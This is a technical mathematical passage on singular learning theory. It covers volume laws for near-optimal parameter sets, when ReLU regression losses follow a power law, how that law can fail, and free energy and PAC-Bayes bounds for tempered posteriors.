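Suppose that K and the prior density φ are globally subanalytic and that the set where K < t has positive prior probability for every t > 0. A uniform density on a box is globally subanalytic, but a normal density on all of R^d isn't, because it falls faster than any inverse power of the distance from the mean.

V(t) is the volume of the set of points (w, s) with K(w) < t and 0 < s < φ(w). As t varies, these sets form a globally subanalytic family, and each has volume at most 1. V is therefore a constructible function of t, by the theorem of Comte and colleagues.

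Near t = 0, a constructible function of one variable has a simple form. Puiseux's lemma expands each globally subanalytic factor in fractional powers of t. Each logarithm has an argument of the form t^r times a unit, so it equals r log t plus the logarithm of the unit, which is itself globally subanalytic. As Kaiser and Ruppert point out, this leaves finitely many Puiseux series multiplied by powers of log t:

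V(t) = Σ c_kj t^(k/q) (log 1/t)^j, with j between 0 and some fixed p.

The series converges for small t. Its coefficients aren't all zero, since V(t) > 0. The term with the smallest power of t dominates, and if several terms share that power, the one with the most logarithms does. Write λ for its power of t and m − 1 for its power of the logarithm. Then

V(t) ~ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1),

the same law as for analytic K. The exponent λ = k/q is rational. It can't be negative because V(t) ≤ 1, and for the same reason m = 1 if λ = 0.

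The exponent λ is zero exactly when W0 contains an open set with positive prior probability, as it does for the dead unit. This is because V(t) tends to the prior probability of W0 as t goes to zero, and W0, being a finite union of cells, has positive volume only if it contains an open set.

The other bounds on λ can fail when K is not analytic. For a nonzero polynomial of degree D on a bounded set, Loi and Pham prove that V(t) is at most a constant times t^(1/D), so λ ≥ 1/D. Piecewise polynomials have no such lower bound, because one of the pieces can be zero. For analytic K, λ is at most d/2, but K = |w| in one dimension has λ = 1. ReLU regression with bounded inputs keeps the upper bound of d/2, because the network's output changes by at most a constant times |w − w0| near an optimal parameter w0, so K ≤ C|w − w0|². If the prior density is positive around w0, the set where K < t contains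 a ball of radius √(t/C), whose probability is of order t^(d/2).

The multiplicity is at most d, as in the analytic case. Kaiser and Ruppert note that each integration adds at most one power of the logarithm. The derivative V′(t) is an integral over the surface K = t, which has d − 1 dimensions, so it contains at most d − 1 powers of the logarithm. When λ > 0, V(t) has the same leading power of the logarithm.

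### From the volume to the integral

A Laplace transform turns the volume law into a statement about the integral of e^(−nK). Since e^(−nK) is the integral of n e^(−nt) over all t > K,

∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = n ∫ e^(−nt) V(t) dt = ∫ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds,

where t and s run from 0 to infinity. Now insert the power law. For large n, log(n/s) is close to log n for all s that matter, and the integral of e^(−s) s^λ is the gamma function Γ(λ + 1). So

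∫ e^(−nK) φ dw ~ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

The negative logarithm of this integral has the same λ and m terms as Watanabe's free energy formula, though the free energy F_n also depends on random fluctuations in the data. The calculation uses V rather than its derivative, so it also works for λ = 0.

### A two-parameter example

Consider a network with three hidden units and two free parameters a and b:

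a · [max(x + b, 0) − 2 max(x, 0) + max(x − b, 0)].

Its output is a triangular bump, equal to a(|b| − |x|) for |x| < |b| and zero elsewhere. Let the inputs be uniform on [−1, 1] and the truth be zero. Then

K(a, b) = ¼ a² ∫ (|b| − |x|)² dx = a²|b|³/6, with x running from −|b| to |b|.

K is a polynomial on each side of the line b = 0, and its third derivative with respect to b jumps there if a isn't zero. On each of the four quadrants, K is already a monomial times a constant, so it needs no further preparation.

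Let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. For a given a, the condition K < t means |b| < (6t/a²)^(1/3). This excludes some values of b only if |a| > √(6t). Integrating over a gives

V(t) = √(6t) + 3(6t)^(1/3) (1 − (6t)^(1/6)) = 3(6t)^(1/3) − 2(6t)^(1/2) for t ≤ 1/6.

So λ = 1/3 and m = 1. With a million samples, the integral of e^(−nK) is about 0.044, and the complexity penalty is about 3.1. If a and b had the same exponent in K, there would also be a logarithmic factor, as for K = w1²w2².

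Unlike the dead unit, this network has no open set of optimal parameters, since W0 is the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, but its kinks still affect λ. The local learning coefficient is 1/3 at every point of the line b = 0 with a ≠ 0. If a nonnegative analytic function vanishes along a smooth curve, its order of vanishing across the curve is even, so its local coefficient is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, except perhaps at isolated points. Here the order is 3, which is possible only because the function has a kink.

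### Why K is globally subanalytic for ReLU regression

Take a ReLU network f(x, w) of any depth, with N inputs and d parameters. Assume that the inputs lie in a polytope P, a bounded convex region with finitely many flat faces, and that their density q is analytic on a neighbourhood of P. Let the truth be another ReLU network f0, with the usual Gaussian noise. Then

K(w) = ½ ∫ (f(x, w) − f0(x))² q(x) dx, with x ranging over P.

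The integrand is globally subanalytic, so K is constructible by Cluckers and Miller's theorem. To prove the power law, it remains to show that K has no logarithms. V(t) involves a second integration, over the set where K < t, and that set may not be globally subanalytic if K contains logarithms.

The input space divides into regions on which the network is affine in x (linear plus a constant). Each region corresponds to an activation pattern, which specifies which hidden units are on (z > 0) and which are off (z ≤ 0), where z is the weighted sum that enters the unit. For a fixed pattern, every z is affine in x with coefficients that are polynomials in w, so the inputs that produce the pattern fill a polytope, which may be empty or lack some of its faces. Cutting this polytope along the kinks of f0 gives smaller polytopes on which f − f0 is affine in x. There are finitely many patterns, and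 each input has exactly one, even when a unit's weights and bias are all zero, because z is then 0 everywhere and the unit counts as off.

Each corner of such a polytope is a point where N of the bounding hyperplanes meet, so by Cramer's rule its coordinates are ratios of polynomials in w. Which corners exist and how they are connected depends only on the signs of finitely many polynomials in w. The parameter space therefore splits into finitely many semialgebraic pieces, within each of which the polytopes keep the same combinatorial shape. Polytopes with zero volume contribute nothing and can be left out. On each piece, the same rule cuts the remaining polytopes into simplices, the N-dimensional versions of triangles, for every w. The corners v0(w), …, vN(w) of each simplex are semialgebraic functions of w. They stay inside P, so they remain bounded even where a denominator in Cramer's rule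 tends to zero.

Next, replace each moving simplex by a fixed one. Let Δ be the simplex of points s with s1, …, sN ≥ 0 and s1 + … + sN ≤ 1. The map

x = v0(w) + s1(v1(w) − v0(w)) + … + sN(vN(w) − v0(w))

takes Δ to the simplex with corners v0(w), …, vN(w). It multiplies volumes by the absolute value of the determinant of the vectors vi(w) − v0(w), which is semialgebraic in w. In the new coordinates, the squared error is a quadratic polynomial in s with semialgebraic coefficients. Each simplex therefore contributes a finite sum of semialgebraic functions of w, each multiplied by an integral of the form

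∫ s^α q(v0 + s1(v1 − v0) + … + sN(vN − v0)) ds, with s ranging over Δ,

where s^α is a monomial of degree at most 2.

The region of integration no longer depends on w. Because q is analytic around P, the integral is an analytic function of the corners on a neighbourhood of the compact set of their possible positions. Its restriction to that set is therefore globally subanalytic, and so is its composition with the semialgebraic functions vi(w). Adding the integrals over the finitely many simplices and joining the finitely many pieces of parameter space shows that K is globally subanalytic. No logarithm appears, because we integrate only over a fixed simplex and the integrand depends analytically on the corners.

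If the density is uniform or any other polynomial, the integrals over Δ are polynomials in the coordinates of the corners, and K is semialgebraic. This agrees with the shifted ReLU example, where K is one cubic polynomial on each side of the optimum. The proof also works for leaky ReLU, max-pooling and clipping, because they are also piecewise linear.

So V(t) follows the power law for any such network if the prior is globally subanalytic. It is unclear whether anyone has published this application to ReLU networks. The argument combines published theorems with elementary steps, but it doesn't have the standing of a peer-reviewed result.

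### When logarithms remain

The proof relies on flat boundaries between activation regions. Networks that multiply activations, as gated units and attention layers do, can have curved ones. Take the unit max(w − x1x2, 0) with w between 0 and 1, inputs uniform on the unit square, and truth zero. The product p = x1x2 has density log(1/p), so

K(w) = ½ ∫ (w − p)² log(1/p) dp = w³ (log(1/w)/6 + 11/36), with p running from 0 to w.

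This K is constructible but not globally subanalytic. With a uniform prior on w, V(t) is close to (18t/log(1/t))^(1/3), which would require m = 2/3.

The density must be analytic for a similar reason. Suppose two inputs on the unit square have a density proportional to 1/(x1 + x2), which is infinite at one corner. The density of x2 alone is then proportional to log((1 + x2)/x2). For the model max(x2 − b, 0) and the truth max(x2, 0), K has a term proportional to b³ log(1/b) when b > 0. The quadratic term still dominates, so λ = 1/2, but this follows from direct calculation rather than the theorem.

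### Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs violate two of the assumptions. They are unbounded, and their density falls faster than any power, so it isn't globally subanalytic. Cutting off the tails doesn't help in general, because a unit may be active only in the tails. For a standard normal input x, the unit max(wx − 1, 0) with small w > 0 is active only if x > 1/w. If the truth is zero, K is close to w⁵ e^(−1/(2w²))/√(2π). By Puiseux's lemma, no globally subanalytic function of w can approach zero this fast as w → 0 unless it equals zero for all small w > 0. If the bias also varies and the prior is uniform on a square around the origin, V(t) shrinks like 1/√(log(1/t)) as t → 0, which is slower than any positive power of t.

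Kaiser and Ruppert study a closely related limit. They fix a globally subanalytic set in two or more dimensions and study how its probability under a mean-zero normal distribution changes with the variance. Shrinking the variance of the inputs has the same effect on a unit as shrinking its incoming weights while keeping its bias fixed. As long as the variance stays above some positive number, the probability is a constructible function of it. As the variance goes to zero, the probability has an asymptotic expansion in fractional powers and logarithms, but the series generally diverges. In general, the probability isn't definable even in the o-minimal structure that adds the exponential function to the globally subanalytic sets.

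Without biases, the power law does hold for Gaussian inputs. If neither the model nor the truth has biases, multiplying the input by r > 0 multiplies both outputs by r, and so the squared error by r². Write each input as x = ru, where u lies on the surface of the cube [−1, 1]^N. Integrating over r leaves

K(w) = C ∫ (f(u, w) − f0(u))² |u|^(−(N+2)) du,

where u ranges over the surface of the cube and C depends only on N. The surface consists of 2N flat faces, and |u|^(−(N+2)) is analytic near each of them because |u| ≥ 1 there. On each face, the network is piecewise linear in the remaining N − 1 coordinates, so the simplex argument applies. K is therefore globally subanalytic, and V(t) follows the power law for bias-free ReLU networks of any depth, again with a globally subanalytic prior. For networks with one hidden layer, the closed formula for two units confirms this: the angle θ enters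 as the arccosine of a number between −1 and 1, and the arccosine is globally subanalytic on that interval.

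## Which losses break the power law?

For globally subanalytic K, the power law for V(t) depends on Puiseux series, whose exponents are rational, and on a theorem about integrals. Both can fail for larger classes of functions, but allowing real powers of w changes little. Let K(w) = |w|^√2, with w uniform on [−1, 1]. Then K < t means |w| < t^(1/√2), so V(t) = t^(1/√2) and λ = 1/√2, about 0.71. No globally subanalytic K has an irrational λ, but calculating the integral of e^(−nK) doesn't require λ to be rational, so the complexity penalty is still λ log n. The same substitution works whenever K = g^r for a nonnegative globally subanalytic g and a real r > 0. The λ of K is then the λ of g divided by r, and m is the same for both.

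### Polynomially bounded structures

Adding all real powers to the globally subanalytic functions gives a larger o-minimal structure. The functions in a structure are called definable. This structure is polynomially bounded, which means that no definable function of one variable grows faster than every power of t as t goes to infinity. Miller proved in 1994 that an o-minimal structure on the real numbers either is polynomially bounded or contains the exponential function. He also proved that in a polynomially bounded structure, every definable function of one variable is either eventually zero or asymptotic to c·t^r for some real r. Replacing t by 1/t gives the same result near zero.

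Rainer (2026) recounts in *Effective Quasianalytic Remez Inequalities on Tame Sets* that some smooth non-analytic functions also generate polynomially bounded structures. They belong to quasianalytic classes, in which bounds on the derivatives ensure that a function's Taylor series at a single point determines the whole function, even if the series doesn't converge. Such a function can't vanish to infinite order at a point unless it is zero everywhere nearby.

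Suppose K has one parameter and the prior is uniform on an interval. The set where K < t is then a finite union of intervals whose endpoints are definable functions of t, so V(t) is definable too, and Miller's theorem gives V(t) ~ c t^λ without logarithms. With more parameters, V(t) is an integral of definable functions and may not be definable itself. For example, V(t) contains a logarithm when K = w1²w2².

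### Bounds from the Łojasiewicz inequality

Even where nobody has proved the power law, the Łojasiewicz inequality traps V(t) between two powers of t. Suppose that f and g are continuous and definable in a polynomially bounded structure on a compact set, and that g is zero wherever f is. Then there are constants C and N with

|g|^N ≤ C|f|.

Valette recounts that Łojasiewicz first needed the case where f is analytic and g is the distance to the zeros of f, to answer a question about dividing distributions by analytic functions.

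Let K be continuous and definable on a compact set W that is the closure of its interior, and let the prior density lie between two positive constants. Suppose W0 has dimension k < d. Taking f = K and g as the distance to W0 shows that every parameter with K < t lies within (Ct)^(1/N) of W0. A tube of radius r around W0 has volume at most of order r^(d−k), so V(t) is at most a constant times t^((d−k)/N).

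To bound V(t) from below, we fix an optimal w0 and take f = |w − w0| and g = K. This gives K^M ≤ C|w − w0| for some M, so every parameter in W closer to w0 than t^M/C has K < t. Rainer notes that, for a set like W, the part inside any ball of radius r ≤ 1 around one of its points has volume at least c·r^θ, for some constants c and θ. Therefore V(t) is at least a constant times t^(Mθ).

The complexity penalty is thus of order log n, as in Watanabe's formula. The bounds don't imply that log V(t)/log t converges, and the inequality alone gives no information about the size of N or M.

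Loi and Pham give explicit exponents for polynomials. For degree D, they prove λ ≥ 1/D by slicing the parameter space with parallel lines that each meet the zeros in finitely many points. On each line, either K or one of its derivatives stays away from zero, which limits the length of the part where K < t. They bound λ from above using the order of vanishing. If K vanishes to order p on a k-dimensional set of interior points, the near-optimal set contains a ball of radius of order t^(1/p) in the directions perpendicular to the k-dimensional set, so λ ≤ (d − k)/p.

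For their example K = x²y²(x² + y²), now on the square [−1, 1]², the degree gives λ ≥ 1/6. K vanishes to order 2 along the axes, so λ ≤ 1/2, and to order 6 at the origin, so λ ≤ 1/3. The exact value is 1/3. The degree bound gets worse with depth. For a chain of L linear layers with one weight each and a true output of zero, K is proportional to (w1⋯wL)², so the degree gives λ ≥ 1/(2L), but the exact value is 1/2 for every L.

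Loi and Pham say that their geometric methods extend to definable functions in o-minimal structures, and refer to Loi's *Volumes of sub-level sets and the decay of oscillatory integrals* for the details. *Hölder–Łojasiewicz inequalities for volumes of tame objects* (2021) estimates volumes of preimages under definable maps, such as the set where K < t.

Rainer's explicit bounds for quasianalytic functions can be very loose. His formula guarantees V(t) ≤ C t^(1/44) for functions on [0, 1] whose j-th derivative is at most A·j! for every j and whose maximum absolute value is at least A/e. This single exponent has to cover every function in the class, including those that vanish to high order.

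### Flat and steep losses

Once the structure contains the exponential function, even the bounds by powers can fail. Let K(w) = exp(−1/w²) with K(0) = 0 and w uniform on [−1, 1]. All derivatives of K vanish at the optimum w = 0. Solving K < t gives w² < 1/log(1/t), so

V(t) = (log 1/t)^(−1/2) for t ≤ 1/e.

V(t) shrinks more slowly than any positive power of t, so the exponent λ = lim log V(t)/log t is zero even though W0 is a single point. This cannot happen when K is globally subanalytic. The integral of e^(−nK) is close to (log n)^(−1/2), so the complexity penalty is about ½ log log n. Fitting this to Watanabe's formula would require λ = 0 and m = 1/2.

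A normal distribution with variance 1 and mean √2·exp(−1/(2w²)) has this K when the true mean is 0. Random fluctuations in the data don't change the result, because most parameters with K < 1/n have K far below 1/n, where the noise is negligible too.

K can also be too steep. Let K(w) = 1/log(1/|w|), again with K(0) = 0, and let w be uniform between −1/e and 1/e. Then V(t) = e^(1−1/t), which falls faster than any power as t approaches 0. V(1/n) is now a poor estimate of the integral of e^(−nK), since −log V(1/n) is n − 1 but the penalty is only about 2√n. Most of the integral comes from parameters with K near 1/√n, which fit much worse than those with K near 1/n but have far more probability under the uniform distribution.

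| K(w) | V(t) | Leading term of the penalty | Leading term for a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | t^(1/2) | ½ log n | 6.9 |
| \|w\|^√2 | t^(1/√2) | (1/√2) log n | 9.8 |
| exp(−1/w²) | (log 1/t)^(−1/2) | ½ log log n | 1.3 |
| 1/log(1/\|w\|) | e^(1−1/t) | 2√n | 2,000 |

### Oscillating losses

The flat and steep examples at least change steadily as t shrinks. Without o-minimality, V(t) can also oscillate. Let

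K(w) = w² exp(½ sin(2 log|w|)), with w uniform on [−1, 1].

K increases with |w|, so V(t) is the positive w at which K(w) = t. The exponent is 1/2, but V(t)/√t keeps oscillating between e^(−1/4) and e^(1/4), or about 0.78 and 1.28, as t → 0, so no constant c satisfies V(t) ~ c t^(1/2). Each cycle spans a decrease in t by a factor of e^(2π), about 535. The zeta function has complex poles with real part −1/2, whereas for analytic K all of its poles are real. The oscillation adds only a bounded amount to the penalty and doesn't change the ½ log n term.

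The exponent itself can fail to exist. Let

K(w) = |w|^p(w), where p(w) = 3 + sin(log log(1/|w|)),

again with w uniform on [−1, 1]. K still increases with |w|, because with L = log(1/|w|) the derivative of log(1/K) with respect to L is 3 + sin(log L) + cos(log L), which is always positive. Now log V(t)/log t equals 1/p(w) at the w where K(w) = t, so it moves between 1/4 and 1/2 without settling. Replacing 3 by a larger number makes K differentiable as many times as one likes, and the exponent still doesn't exist. The oscillation is extremely slow, however. The ratio reaches 1/4 at t ≈ 4·10^(−9) and returns to 1/2 only at t ≈ 10^(−97), so no data set could reveal it.

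With only one parameter, V(t) always has an exponent if K is infinitely differentiable and has a zero, and the prior is uniform on a compact interval. If all derivatives of K vanish at some zero, then for every N, V(t) is at least a constant times t^(1/N), so the exponent is 0. Otherwise every zero has finite order, so there are only finitely many, and V(t) ~ c t^(1/p), where p is the highest order among them.

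With four parameters, this guarantee disappears. The points x in three dimensions with (|x|² − s)² < t fill a ball of volume proportional to t^(3/4) if s = 0. If s is much larger than √t, they form a thin shell around the sphere of radius √s, with volume proportional to √s·√t. Add a fourth parameter y and let

K(x, y) = (|x|² − s(y))² + e(y),

where s and e are zero at y = 0 and positive elsewhere, so that W0 is a single point. As y approaches 0, let both functions descend in smooth steps to levels s_j and e_j, with s reaching s_j before e starts to leave e_(j−1). For large j, set s_j = √e_(j−1) and e_j = s_j^j.

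At t = e_(j−1), K < t holds only where s(y) ≤ √t, so V(t) is at most a constant times t^(3/4). At t = 2e_j, the set where K < t also includes the shells of radius √s_j. Since s_j is about t^(1/j), their volume is close to t^(1/2). The ratio log V(t)/log t therefore keeps moving between 1/2 and 3/4. If each step is half as wide as the one before, K is still infinitely differentiable at y = 0, because the levels fall so much faster than the widths.

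### Is V(t) definable when K is?

O-minimality rules out such oscillations in K, but V(t) is an integral and may not be definable in the same structure as K. V(t) still has an exponent if it is definable in some o-minimal structure, even if that structure is not the one that defines K. In a polynomially bounded structure, the exponent exists by Miller's theorem. Any other o-minimal structure contains the exponential function and therefore the logarithm, so log V(t)/log t is definable. A definable function of one variable is eventually monotone, so this ratio has a limit, possibly infinite.

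The antiderivative of a one-variable function definable in an o-minimal structure may not be definable in that structure, but it is always definable in a larger o-minimal structure, the Pfaffian closure. *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* (2022) gives the example of the integral of e^(−v²) from 0 to u, which, as a function of u, isn't definable in the structure generated by the globally subanalytic functions and the exponential. The paper calls questions about such integrals in more than one variable "quite open", and Cluckers and Miller likewise describe integrals in o-minimal structures as very little understood. The Pfaffian closure therefore doesn't settle whether V(t) is definable in an o-minimal structure when there are two or more parameters.

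The power law still holds for some special classes of functions. *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions* (2023) proves that power-constructible functions, which are built from real powers and logarithms of globally subanalytic functions, stay in their class after integration. So a globally subanalytic K still gives a power law if the prior density is a real power such as |w|^√2 near the optimum. The theorem about finite volumes in *Definability of the Integrability Locus in Polynomially Bounded o-Minimal Structures* does not help here, because V(t) is always finite.

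### Which failures could a network show?

For ReLU regression with bounded inputs, the bound K ≤ C|w − w0|² rules out the steep loss. If the input density is analytic and the prior is globally subanalytic, the power law holds, which also rules out the other failures. Sine activations don't break the power law as long as inputs and weights are bounded. *Exponential periods and o-minimality* (2020) points out that the sine on the whole real line isn't definable in any o-minimal structure.

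The flat loss is the most realistic way for the power law to fail. V(t) had the same (log 1/t)^(−1/2) behaviour for the earlier ReLU unit with a bias and Gaussian inputs. Losses can flatten in a similar way when the optimum lies at infinity. In practice, the effect on the penalty is small, since ½ log log n is about 1.7 even at n = 10^12 samples.

Oscillation can come from the inputs. Let x have the Cantor distribution: its base-3 digits are independently 0 or 2 with equal probability. Take the single unit max(x − b, 0), let the truth be zero, and let b be uniform on [0, 1]. The inputs in [1 − ε/3, 1] are a copy of those in [1 − ε, 1], shrunk by a factor of 3 and with half the probability. Their squared errors are 9 times smaller, so

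K(1 − ε/3) = K(1 − ε)/18, and therefore V(t/18) = V(t)/3.

The exponent λ = log 3/log 18 ≈ 0.38 is irrational. V(t)/t^λ can't converge, because that would require K(1 − ε) to be a pure power of ε, but the second derivative of K is the Cantor distribution function, which is constant on infinitely many intervals. The ratio oscillates by only a little over 1%.

A computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so K is piecewise polynomial for any stored inputs and the power law holds for small enough t. If the Cantor inputs have 20 base-3 digits, V(t) levels off at 3^(−20), which formally makes λ = 0. But this happens only when t is around 10^(−25), so the relevant exponent for any realistic number of samples is still 0.38.

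## Does the free energy formula hold without analyticity?

A law for V(t) isn't enough to prove the free energy formula, because the free energy contains the random function K_n instead of K. Where K is about 1/n, the noise in nK_n is as large as nK, and Watanabe's method of controlling that noise requires a power series that ReLU networks don't have.

For regression with Gaussian noise, elementary inequalities show that tempered posteriors with β < 1 obey the formula whenever the volume law holds. At β = 1, the λ log n term remains, but the log log n term can change.

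Assume from here on that the parameter set is compact, the inputs are bounded, the noise ε is standard normal and the truth is realizable. Write Δ(x,w) for the network's output minus the true output. Then K is half the mean of Δ², and

nK_n(w) = Σ (½Δ(X_i,w)² − ε_i Δ(X_i,w)).

Let I(n) be the integral of e^(−nK) against the prior, and let Z_n(β) be the integral of e^(−βnK_n). The complexity penalty at inverse temperature β is −log Z_n(β), and F_n = nL_n(w0) − log Z_n(1).

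### An upper bound from Jensen's inequality

Nagayasu and Watanabe use a bound that needs no analyticity at all. If S is the entropy of the truth, which equals L(w0) here, then for every n

E[F_n] ≤ nS − log I(n).

To see why, take any probability density ρ on W that doesn't depend on the data. Jensen's inequality for the logarithm gives

−log Z_n(1) ≤ ∫ nK_n ρ dw + ∫ ρ log(ρ/φ) dw.

Taking expected values turns K_n into K. With ρ = e^(−nK)φ/I(n), the right-hand side becomes exactly −log I(n).

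A different ρ gives a bound for the random variable itself. Let ρ be the prior restricted to the parameters with K < 1/n. The last integral is then −log V(1/n). The average of nK_n under ρ is a sum of squares with mean at most 1 plus a noise term with mean zero and variance at most 2. Both terms are bounded in probability, so the penalty is at most λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1). The same proof works for every β > 0.

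### A matching lower bound for β below 1

A lower bound on the penalty is an upper bound on Z_n(β). Fix a parameter w and a β between 0 and 1, and consider the likelihood ratio of one observation, raised to the power β. Averaging over the noise at input x gives

exp(−½βΔ² + ½β²Δ²) = exp(−½β(1 − β)Δ²).

Next, average over x. Because the outputs are bounded, |Δ| ≤ B for some B, so the exponent u = ½β(1 − β)Δ² lies between 0 and U = ½β(1 − β)B². On that range, the convex function e^(−u) lies below the straight line 1 − u(1 − e^(−U))/U. The mean of u is β(1 − β)K, so the average over x is at most 1 − cK, and hence at most e^(−cK), with

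c = β(1 − β)(1 − e^(−U))/U.

The n observations are independent, so E[e^(−βnK_n(w))] ≤ e^(−cnK(w)). Integrating over the prior gives E[Z_n(β)] ≤ I(cn). We may swap the integral and the expected value because everything is positive. By Markov's inequality, Z_n(β) exceeds A·I(cn) with probability at most 1/A. Together with the upper bound, this proves

−log Z_n(β) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1) for every fixed β < 1.

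The only property of the network that enters, apart from bounded outputs, is the volume law. For expected values, Jensen's inequality gives bounds at every sample size:

−log I(cn) ≤ E[−log Z_n(β)] ≤ −log I(βn).

With β = ½ and B = 1, c is about 0.235, and for large n the two sides differ by only about 0.76λ.

Repeating the calculation with an extra factor K inside the integral shows that the posterior average of K is O_p(1/n). A typical draw from the tempered posterior therefore has K of order at most 1/n, as expected from the volume law.

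The argument also covers β = 1/log n, the temperature that Watanabe uses to get information about λ from posterior samples. As β goes to zero, c/β tends to 1, so the two bounds agree in the limit. The ratio Z_n(β)/I(βn) then has a mean of at most 1 + o(1) and its logarithm has a mean of at least 0, so the ratio must tend to 1 in probability.

The posterior average of nK_n is the derivative of −log Z_n(β) with respect to β. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, shows that the derivative of any tempered average is a posterior covariance with the log likelihood, in both regular and singular models. The second derivative of −log Z_n(β) is therefore minus the posterior variance of nK_n, so the function is concave and its slope at any point lies between the slopes of chords on either side. It follows that at β = 1/log n, the posterior average of nK_n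 is λ log n plus an error of smaller order than log n. Watanabe's proof gives a smaller error, of order √(log n), but relies on the power series.

### PAC-Bayes bounds from λ

PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees for parameters drawn from a distribution that depends on the data, and they hold with high probability at a finite sample size. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, derive such bounds with the same tools: exponential moments, an exchange of integrals and Markov's inequality. They study Gibbs posteriors, which can use any loss and have density proportional to the prior times e^(−ω · total loss). With the log loss, this is the tempered posterior with β = ω.

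Let ℓ be the loss of w on a random data point minus the loss of an optimal parameter, and let R(w) be its mean. Wang and Yang assume a compact parameter set, independent data, and constants C and s such that for all w

E[e^(ω(ℓ − R))] ≤ e^(ω²CR/2) whenever |ω| ≤ s.

For small ω, this implies that the variance of ℓ is at most C times its mean, so it is a stronger relative of relatively finite variance. If 0 < ω < min(2/C, s), then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior average of R is at most

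2/((1 − ωC/2)ωn) · [−log ∫ e^(−½(1 + ωC/2)ωnR) φ dw + log(2/δ)].

Up to this point the theorem doesn't require analyticity. To bring in λ, they replace the negative log integral with λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, citing Watanabe's expansion for analytic models, although the volume law is enough for this step. They also apply the bound to realizable ReLU regression with a positive continuous prior, bounded outputs and noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. There they use Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper bound on λ, which doesn't depend on analyticity because it comes from bounding the integral directly.

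The condition on ω excludes ordinary Bayesian inference. For the log loss and a realizable truth, E[e^(−ℓ)] = 1 at every w. If the assumption held at ω = −1, it would therefore imply e^R ≤ e^(CR/2), so C ≥ 2 and 2/C ≤ 1. If it doesn't hold at −1, then s < 1.

The usable range is often much smaller. For squared loss with outputs bounded by B0 and noise of variance σ², the paper's constant is C = 32B0² + 4σ², so B0 = σ = 1 gives C = 36 and ω < 1/18. Squared error is twice the Gaussian log loss, up to a constant, so this limit corresponds to β < 1/9, whereas the direct Gaussian calculation allows every β < 1. Even with the most favourable ω, the factor in front of the brackets is 144/n, which makes the bound about 144 λ log n/n plus a constant over n. The posterior average is actually O_p(1/n) in the Gaussian case.

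For classification with the logistic loss, Wang and Yang verify their moment condition only for predictors near the optimal one, but the theorem assumes it for all w. This gap looks easy to fix because the loss stays strictly convex when the network's outputs are bounded, so a larger C should cover the remaining predictors.

The unspecified constant is a bigger limitation for large models. In the matrix completion example, the model writes a d1 × d2 matrix as the product of a d1 × H and an H × d2 matrix, and the constant is of order H²(d1 + d2) times a logarithm. That is more than the number of parameters, H(d1 + d2), so the constant can exceed λ log n unless the sample is enormous.

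### What goes wrong at β = 1

At β = 1, the exponent ½β(1 − β)Δ² is zero. The likelihood ratio has mean 1 at every parameter because the model's density integrates to 1. So E[Z_n(1)] = 1, and Markov's inequality implies only that Z_n(1) is bounded in probability, which gives no information about λ.

The formula still holds at β = 1 for analytic models, so the trouble might lie only in the method. One way around it uses the maximum log likelihood ratio, M_n = max over w of −nK_n(w). Writing e^(−nK_n) as e^(−βnK_n) · e^(−(1−β)nK_n) shows that

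Z_n(1) ≤ e^((1−β)M_n) Z_n(β).

If M_n stays bounded in probability, the result for β = ½ also holds for β = 1. M_n is bounded in probability for analytic models on a compact set, because in Watanabe's coordinates −nK_n = √n u^k ξ_n − n u^(2k), which is at most ξ_n²/4, and the maximum of ξ_n² converges in distribution.

*Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability* (Rynkiewicz, 2013) proves a similar result without analyticity, for networks with one hidden layer, more hidden units than the true function needs and weights in a compact set. The activation and its first two derivatives must be bounded. The best-fitting network then has a lower total squared error on the training data than the true function, and the difference converges in distribution to σ² times the maximum of a squared Gaussian process. The noise need not be normal.

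This theorem requires the normalized differences Δ/√E[Δ²] to form a Donsker class, which is a family of functions for which the central limit theorem holds uniformly. This condition is hard to meet near W0, where the numerator and denominator both vanish. As several units merge into one, the normalized difference approaches a combination of the activation φ and its derivatives φ′ and φ″. For tanh these are smooth functions, but a ReLU's second derivative is an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, which is not a square-integrable function.

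### A narrow bump that can sit anywhere

Three ReLU units can approximate that spike with bounded weights. They form the triangular bump from the earlier two-parameter example, with slope a and half-width b, but the centre τ can now vary too. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and the truth be zero. As long as the bump lies inside the input range, K = a²b³/3. Dividing the bump by √K gives a function with mean square 2 and height √(3/b). As b goes to zero, this function tends to zero at every x other than τ, but its mean square stays 2, so it has no limit in L², where Watanabe's a(x,u) would have to be continuous. Narrow bumps at different positions don't overlap, so arbitrarily many of them can be uncorrelated, and the class isn't Donsker.

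How fast does M_n grow if a is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1? For a given position and width, the log likelihood ratio is about √(2nK)·ξ − nK, where ξ is a standard normal variable. The best slope makes nK = ½ξ² and gains ½ξ². There is room for about N = 1/b separate bumps, and the largest of N independent values of ½ξ² is about log N. To gain that much, a bump needs nK ≈ log N, and since |a| ≤ 1, its half-width b must be at least (3 log N/n)^(1/3). That limits N to about n^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so

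M_n ≈ (1/3) log n.

This heuristic estimate is about 4.6 for a million samples. Narrower bumps don't help because their slope can't be large enough to fit the noise. The expected loss at the parameter that attains the maximum exceeds the minimum by about log n/(3n), which shrinks more slowly than the C/n law for maximum likelihood in analytic models.

Statisticians have long known this effect in tanh networks. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, considers networks with one input, no limit on the weights, and at least two more hidden units than the truth needs. He proves that for some δ > 0, the probability that M_n ≥ δ log n stays above a positive number as n grows. A tanh unit with a very large weight is nearly a step function, and the difference of two steps is close to 1 on a short interval and 0 elsewhere. Fukumizu divides part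 of the input range into n^γ such intervals, for a small γ > 0, and uses the fact that the maximum of m independent standard normals is about √(2 log m).

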